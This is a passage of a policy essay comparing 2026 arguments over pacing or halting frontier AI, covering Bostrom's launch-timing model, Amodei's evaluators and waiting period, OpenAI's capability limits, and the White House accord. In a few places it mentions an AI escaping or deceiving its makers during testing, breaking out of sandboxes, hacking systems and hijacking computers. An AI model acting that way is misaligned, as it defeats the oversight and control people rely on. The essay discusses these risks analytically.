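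One objection to that conclusion, which Bostrom considers, is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. On that view, old people would have little claim to an early launch, and young people would have much to lose from one. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence that they would gamble with everyone else's. Bostrom accepts that many of them would want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks young people's concern for their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out.

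### Moving quickly and then pausing

The calculations so far assume that research reduces the risk at a constant pace. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 rests on a similar idea.

In one of his scenarios, such a system already exists. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. The best pause before full deployment lasts about four months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when the rate of progress drops. After 1.3 years, a starting risk of 20% has fallen to about 10%.

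Another scenario puts the capable system five years away, with research cutting the risk by 5% a year until then. If the starting risk is 20% and developers could skip the five years, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would give up five years of slow progress on safety to sooner reach the faster progress that begins once the system exists.

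Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than fixing the date in advance. Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the new system is, and developers test it each time they have cut its risk by another fifth. Riskier systems are more likely to fail, so the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In the scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. The improvement is small partly because Bostrom assumes crude tests, which can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

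The advice to hurry and then pause depends on the assumed burst of progress, and the 70% and 25% are illustrative rather than measured. The calculation also places all the danger at deployment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligent system could escape or deceive its makers while they were still studying it, so the period Bostrom treats as the most productive would also be one of the most dangerous.

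Competition also makes Bostrom's advice hard to follow. A developer can pause at the end only if it has a lead over its rivals or they pause too, and Bostrom says that current leads are a few months. A company that moved quickly at first, as he advises, might reach the final stage at the same time as its competitors and be unable to pause.

He is also wary of government-imposed pauses. The paper lists more than a dozen ways one could do harm, such as by starting too early, driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent by default. He thinks a short pause by the leading company is less dangerous, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. He says his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

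### Whether superintelligence is the only route to a long life

The comparison with surgery depends on there being no other treatment. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that within five years doctors will be able to slow age-related decline by 90%. He writes that it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit, and the delay would harm them no more than a ten-year wait does today.

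But he never estimates how likely this is. One LessWrong commenter objected to the omission, since the paper explores the pace of safety research in great detail and this is the one development that, by its own account, could postpone the best date by decades. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. Others asked about cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up.

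The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence would leave AI short of superintelligence legal. If such systems could find treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, a ban would delay only the benefits that require superintelligence. Nobody knows how large a share of the total those are. Bostrom implicitly assumes they are nearly all of it when he compares building superintelligence now with never building it, since average remaining life expectancy stays at 40 years in his case without superintelligence.

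He also assumes that everyone would get the 1,400 years, but another commenter suggested that only billionaires might. If 3,000 people lived to 1,400 and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Even if one person in a hundred received the full benefit, the average would rise only from 40 years to about 54, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 25%.

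Bostrom's formulas leave out outcomes worse than death, and including them would lower the risk worth taking. Several commenters pointed out, for example, that a small group in control of a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The formulas could also err in the other direction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of misalignment could be higher than the chance of extinction he uses.

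### Whose choice, and whose future

A heart patient decides whether to have her own operation, but nobody could opt out of the building of superintelligence. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the paper leaves out the patient's wishes. He wrote that people want more than healthy years, and may also want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end.

Bostrom answered that someone can analyse an operation to inform a patient's choice without making the choice for her. He also said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that he sees it as one part of a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives some weight to several theories. That is a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't give anyone permission to build superintelligence.

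Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was harsher. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to decide for society as if only the welfare of people now alive mattered, and added that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they were serving their present citizens than as if they were neutral between them and all possible future people. For example, they spend much less on nuclear waste than on amenities for the living. Habryka granted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive is content. He is right, and the paper's calculations assume that indifference.

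Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his formulas can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. For people now alive, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to 97% of them certainly dying and the rest living long lives. This led a commenter to a more unsettling objection, which is that almost anyone would find the second option monstrous, and the first is worse if the future matters at all, because it would probably leave no survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, and that a lottery also creates great inequality between those who live and those who die. These differences are real, but they don't make extinction the better outcome.

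### How the answer changes if future people count

On the impersonal view, humanity's survival matters most. Ordinary deaths during a delay are still bad, but they do not reduce the number of people who can live later. The main drawback of waiting another year is therefore the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence arrives. The waiting rule is the same, except that it uses the yearly chance of such a disaster instead of the yearly death rate.

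Suppose this chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20%. If research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about 29 years. Waiting that long brings the risk below 1% and raises humanity's chance of surviving both dangers from 80% to 96%. In Bostrom's calculation for people now alive, the best delay in the same case was eight months.

If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the person-affecting view implies launching at once, while the impersonal view implies waiting about 79 years. By then nearly everyone now alive would be dead, and the delay would have raised humanity's chance of survival only from 80% to 84%. Some people find that trade-off intolerable. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the extraordinary moral weight that such reasoning gives to extinction, and traces the reasoning to Bostrom's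 own 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*.

Few people hold either view in its pure form, and one LessWrong commenter tested a compromise. He kept Bostrom's first timing calculation, including its high death rate, but supposed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still live about 1,000 more years on average, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The compromise delayed every launch in Bostrom's table by at least four years, or by at least 28 if people would give up half their life expectancy.

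The best date in Bostrom's sense is therefore an unreliable guide to policy. Near that date, people now alive lose little by waiting longer, while the chance of extinction can keep falling steeply. Someone who gives future generations even modest weight should favour a delay of years in most of these cases, if researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer. If they can't make it safer, Bostrom's objection to a long ban is much harder to answer, because people would go on dying while the danger stayed the same.

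## The case for continuing at a slower pace

In his September essay, Amodei argued that AI developers must slow down. He thinks that if they gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, and spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He holds this view despite having personal reasons to hurry. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

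In Bostrom's terms, continuing at a slower pace is a bet that research done now cuts the risk quickly. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong, which the models of 2023 were not. He also warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

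Pacing appeals to people who dislike the idea of a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that halting progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing means speeding up or slowing down according to how well institutions are coping. He also complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, so its supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

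### What the industry's employees asked for

The idea had wide support inside the industry before Amodei's essay. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They write that the world lacks such tools and that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

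The signatories did not ask for a slowdown. People who want to stop now and people who want only the ability to stop in an emergency could both sign, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many want to go slower now. Their individual comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, spoke only of a "possible need" for coordination, though he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

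### Evaluators, democracies and rivals

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. The first is for every frontier developer to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

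*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and that Anthropic has no editorial control over what they publish. Under the same terms, Anthropic may redact passages for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, but the evaluators may say publicly when a redaction mattered, as METR did in its October assessment.

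Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The political scientist David Karpf rejects the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who catches Anthropic breaking a promise can publish the fact, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. This is a good objection to the voluntary version of the proposal, and only a law would resolve it.

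In the second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to mediate and grant a waiver. He also wants regulation that covers every American frontier developer, so that no company loses customers by being careful. According to Parekh, Amodei's preferred tool is a "checkpoint". A model that can break out of common sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test software, would need certified alignment properties before release.

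The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, starting with what Amodei thinks is most achievable. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible, but thinks testing before release, under a global standards body, would be hard to enforce. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles, is barely possible, and that a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

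If China doesn't join a slowdown, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. If American developers are nine months ahead and Chinese developers keep up their present speed, the Americans can give up at most nine months before China catches up. So Amodei wants to make the lead as long as possible by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by cracking down on smuggling and the theft of models. Anthropic had already urged tighter controls on Chinese access to computing power when it published two scenarios for 2028.

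These demands make the third step harder. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, pointed out that the July statement requires cooperation with China, whose access to the technology Anthropic wants to restrict. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry criticized the September essay.

An American slowdown may shrink the country's lead over China by less than the length of the slowdown. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and can steal American methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American companies had weaker models, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy and would slow down too. How much they would slow is unknown, and the effect would shrink as Chinese developers came to rely more on their own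 research.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined legislation for the plan, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The government could block models that reached certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved to match.

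The outline is stricter than the September checkpoint, which applied to a model before its release. Under the outline, the government could also stop a company from training a model or using it internally, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This matters because a model that does AI research inside a company could be dangerous long before its release.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz, one of his sharpest critics, agrees strongly with both points.

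The speed limit is the most original of the five. Amodei now treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from having AI write code that filters data to what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human help. He thinks models may soon be capable of the full version and that no company should attempt it. To draw a line between these extremes, he proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period. He compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction in check.

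Making a company wait before it uses a new model for research delays that research by less than the length of the wait. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and cannot use it for research until 30 April. Its researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new one would have made them 20% faster, they do in sixty days what they could have done in fifty, so the company loses ten days. If it would have doubled their speed, the company loses thirty. The wait therefore delays research most when AI is speeding up its own development most.

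*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total delay over many generations of models, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop. It estimates that the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

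Both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, so neither confirms the other, and both are very uncertain. Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even so, the wait adds much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or from the fifth principle.

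Lifland and Amodei disagree about how to write that fifth principle. Lifland would cap the computing power that a company may spend on AI research, while Amodei thinks companies could get round limits on ingredients such as computing power more easily than limits on ability. An inspector can count chips, but a company that finds a better algorithm gets more research out of the same chips. A limit on ability avoids that problem, but someone has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and that judgement will be contested because the science of risk assessment is immature. A law could use both limits, with the cap as a backstop in case the judgement is wrong.

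### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) sets out the proposal's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

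The proposal develops Pachocki's idea of common limits on measured ability. The suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Its advantage is that it is a single number that different companies can compute if they agree on the text. But it does not directly measure whether a model can plan an attack or deceive an evaluator, and no score marks the point at which a model becomes too clever for people to control.

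Altman and Brockman seem aware of this, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that could not demonstrate its safeguards, but it is fair until someone specifies the missing details.

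OpenAI also wants to build the self-improving AI that makes limits urgent. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki called in September for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself, and expected companies to slow down voluntarily. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher, and using it to work on alignment, as part of the company's first goal. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause, and both depend on rivals being willing to wait.

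### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the usual picture of AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, a pause is only one way to reduce the risk. A careful developer that paused would delay cures and stop supplying well-built AI, which may be among the best defences against AI that somebody else has built badly or uses maliciously.

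His objection is weaker than the words "infeasible and undesirable" suggest. A week after the November essay, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Anthropic's CEO would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. Of his reasons against a pause, such a freeze would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. If he would accept it anyway, competition must be his main reason for opposing a pause.

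In June, Anthropic made a similar conditional commitment, saying it expected to slow or pause if its rivals verifiably did so. This is more useful than a refusal because it gives rivals reason to believe that their restraint would not simply hand Anthropic the lead. But if five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five carry on. They need a common starting date, an agreed list of who has to take part, and someone to check compliance. The employees asked for tools of this kind in their statement. Anthropic also said only what it "expected" to do, which leaves it room to decide later that a rival's pause was not good enough.

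### Whether a careful developer makes its rivals safer

Anthropic builds frontier models to create what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which it adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes other companies to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect.

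He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In the introduction's invented example, the two companies are equally likely to build first, and the risk is 10% if the careful company does and 20% if its rival does. If the rival copies the careful company's methods and its risk falls to 14%, the overall risk is 12% if the careful company carries on, against 20% if it closes. Hurrying adds six points to each company's risk, which raises the 12% to 18%, still slightly better than closing. On these numbers, the careful company does more good than harm as long as its influence takes more than two points off its rival's risk.

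The response to embedded evaluators is the best recent evidence that rivals copy safety measures. On the day Amodei announced them, Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). The White House later advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. But a company can let in evaluators without slowing down much. A stronger test is whether rivals copy the waiting period, which takes away research time.

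Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but sees how it could mislead. People who want a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to fit in, and other companies may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He also points to Amodei's admission that the method works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. If Anthropic could have most of the influence from second place, it could accelerate the field less. Amodei says only that the effect is weaker there, and nobody has measured by how much.

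Commercial interest makes the question harder for outsiders to judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei answers such doubts by saying that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. A careful company with mixed motives can still improve its rivals, but the public has little reason to take its word that it does.

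### What a wiser civilisation would do

Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have, states that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and closer attention to the moral status of AI systems. Anthropic describes its own strategy as a bet that it is better to take part and try to shape the technology than to abstain.

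Anthropic can accept this without supporting a ban, since a cautious civilisation might still build superintelligence eventually. But the company cannot then claim that a careful world would choose the present pace. It can only defend its work as what a single developer should do while others build. That defence would fail if the others were willing to stop, or if Anthropic did more to speed them up than to improve how they build.

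A fishing captain who wants a limit on catches can reasonably keep fishing until there is one, because other boats would take whatever he left. That excuse gets weaker as the possible harm grows. He should also help bring about the limit he says the fishery needs, and accept it when it comes. Anthropic's support for binding legislation is what one would expect from such a captain.

### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

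The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's proposed law but thinks his strategy is wrong. Lifland notes that the November essay has little about international coordination, and infers that Amodei expects a slowdown within the United States to make the risk very small. Lifland believes that reducing the risk that far would take many years, because he doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

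He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

China would have a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up, and a lead of several months could disappear before anyone was sure that the talks had failed. A pause with a fixed end date, renewable only if the negotiations were making progress, would limit that loss. Amodei's approach has the opposite problem, because if each side waits for proof that the other has stopped, the negotiations may never become urgent enough to succeed.

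To justify his plan, Amodei would have to show that researchers can solve the most dangerous alignment problems before the United States loses its lead. So far he has given reasons for hope, but no list of problems or date by which he expects solutions. Lifland would have to show that the work needs many years, and that China is more likely to agree to stop after an American pause than before one. If alignment takes a decade, as Lifland fears, and China is unwilling to stop, as Amodei fears, neither plan makes superintelligence safe.

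### Whether careful operation is enough

Mowshowitz disputes the premise that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, the idea that a developer can make the risk acceptable by doing its job very well and being moderately cautious. He objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers make matters worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a race to the top leads companies to copy a standard that would not protect them, while they approach the danger sooner.

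His objection depends on the difference between carelessness and ignorance. Before anyone knew about germs, a skilled surgeon could do everything the profession recommended and still lose patients to infection. More care of the same kind would not have saved them. If alignment is like that, evaluators could confirm that a company had followed every procedure, and the model might still be dangerous because nobody knew the right procedure.

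Amodei partly answers this, because he wants to slow down so that researchers can learn more. But a slower pace helps against ignorance only if developers wait for the discovery, however long it takes, and a schedule set by the lead over China does not guarantee that they will. He would have to show that methods that work on present models will keep working on models that are more capable than the people checking them. He would also have to say what probability he means by "very small", because a 1% chance of losing control of the world would be small by the standards of a business venture but enormous by those of a power station.

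Mowshowitz would have to show that much of the risk remains however well developers work, and the success of safeguards on today's systems is evidence somewhat against this. If Amodei is right, developers should get better at predicting how each new model will misbehave, and at preventing it before they train the model. If they keep finding serious faults they did not foresee in models they built as carefully as they knew how, that would favour Mowshowitz.

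## The case against slowing down

Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz disagree about how much AI development should slow down and for how long. President Trump thinks it should not slow down at all. Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay enormous benefits, give China the lead, guard against a danger that may never arise, and protect the companies already ahead. These arguments do not depend on one another, and in places they conflict.

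### What people would go without

In September Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If he is even partly right about its importance, a short delay would be expensive, because an economy that starts growing faster two years late never catches up with where it would have been. If, for illustration, AI raised growth from 2% to 4% a year, a two-year delay would leave the economy nearly 4% smaller at every later date, or more than $1 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. New treatments would also come too late for some patients, a loss that Bostrom tried to measure.

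A more immediate worry is defence against cyberattacks. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes models that can find security flaws in software with extraordinary speed and precision. A hospital or a power company can use one to repair its systems before anyone attacks them. Criminals and hostile governments will use whatever models they can get, so a rule that slows only law-abiding developers could leave defenders with the weaker tools.

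Pacing would reduce later output much less than a ban would. Lifland estimates that Amodei's waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by only about four months. With the same invented growth rates, a delay of that length would reduce later output by about 0.6%. It would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an economy-ending catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

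The argument from lost benefits is also weaker if most of those benefits could come from models short of superintelligence, which the petition for a ban would leave legal. Better AI might design a drug in a week, but the drug would still need years of clinical trials. Faster progress gives defenders better tools, but it does the same for attackers, and developers can withhold a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

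### Losing the lead to China

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay because he feared losing ground to China, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also turned down cooperation on safety, despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping. The administration had described AI as a contest from early on, and the full title of its *2025 AI Action Plan* begins "Winning the Race".

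An American ban on superintelligence would not bind Chinese companies. If they built it, Americans would still face whatever danger it posed and would have lost any say in how its makers designed or used it. A lead in AI may matter more than a lead in most technologies, because AI now helps to build its successors. A country slightly ahead when research became largely automatic might gain a lead that no rival could close. Amodei accepts much of this reasoning, so he would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows.

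But this reasoning assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could, an American superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as a Chinese one, and there would be no benefit to winning the race. Someone who thinks control is likely but uncertain has to weigh the added risk of losing control if the US rushes against the added risk of a superintelligence that obeys the Chinese government if the US slows down. In public, Trump has talked mainly about the risk from China.

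The case for racing also depends on how Chinese developers would respond to an American pause. If they depend on American models as much as Lifland and his colleagues believe, the pause would slow them too. The argument also applies only if the United States stops alone. An agreement that bound both countries, with inspections that each trusted, would not give either the lead. Some supporters of an international halt admit that the United States would lose its advantage, but they would accept that because they think the race is more dangerous. Trump has declined to explore cooperation, which makes it harder to find out whether China would agree.

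### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. The text, titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, is one page long, followed by a page of signatures.

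Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in the words quoted by Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
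2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution, but it names no penalty for a company that violates it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own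 evaluators and keep the findings private.

The four layers place no limit on the pace of development, although the summit followed weeks of public calls from company heads to slow down. An auditor applying them would check whether a company's controls work as the company intended. A company could double the speed at which it improves its models and still pass every audit if those controls kept working. The accord contains the core of Amodei's first step, outside evaluation, but none of his second, a limit on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start".

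David Sacks said approvingly that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which he prefers to waiting for a treaty. Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. They have a reasonable point about timing, since a treaty with China could take years and may never come, while a company can hire an auditor in weeks. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its head is the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. By 6 December, the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards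 and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This is a good argument against doing nothing until a treaty is ready, but not against seeking one, since companies can hire auditors while governments negotiate. Accepting responsibility also does not change the incentives that worry supporters of a slowdown. A chief executive who wants to be careful still loses customers if a rival releases a better model first. The article from The Conversation cites Boeing's 737 Max as a warning, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died.

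Other critics think the accord is too weak even as a system of audits. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a "giant loophole". Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules, but her question is fair. An auditor that the company selects and pays, with no outside standard to meet, has little reason to fail its client.

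The administration's record also counts against leaving safety to the companies. Trump began his second term promising to free AI from government constraints, but by May 2026, Axios reported, his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, mainly because of what they could do to computer security. According to a Hoover Institution essay, he withdrew a draft executive order that he said "could’ve been a blocker" to American AI. On 2 June he signed a milder one, which set up a voluntary system for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues that opponents of regulation had "the most sympathetic administration imaginable" and still lost, because the models' abilities mattered more than lobbying.

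That history shows how quickly new evidence can change an official position. So far, the White House has moved towards inspecting models before release, but Trump still opposes slowing their development.

Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the accord. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". This may make the disagreement harder to follow, because under the new term a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban every chatbot.

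### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI is about to transform the world very quickly, which Trump, Amodei and Yudkowsky all take for granted. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, changing a great deal but over decades and under human control.

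"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on people and institutions, which change slowly. Factories gained little when their owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Hospitals and courts may take as long to reorganise around AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

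Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the fear of "superintelligence" is confused. They argue that intelligence is not a single scale on which a machine can surpass people, and that safety depends on power, the ability to change the world. People have always increased their power with tools, so the useful comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI tools of their own. In some tasks, there may be little room to do better than people. For example, they predict that AI will not greatly outperform trained human forecasters at predicting elections, because so much of the outcome is unpredictable.

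"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that many jobs will turn into supervising AI systems, with audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs like those companies already use for dangerous machinery. It argues that a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed at smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. The paper recommends that governments make society more resilient, for instance by improving cyber defences. It argues that restrictions on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce, and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures could then affect everyone at once.

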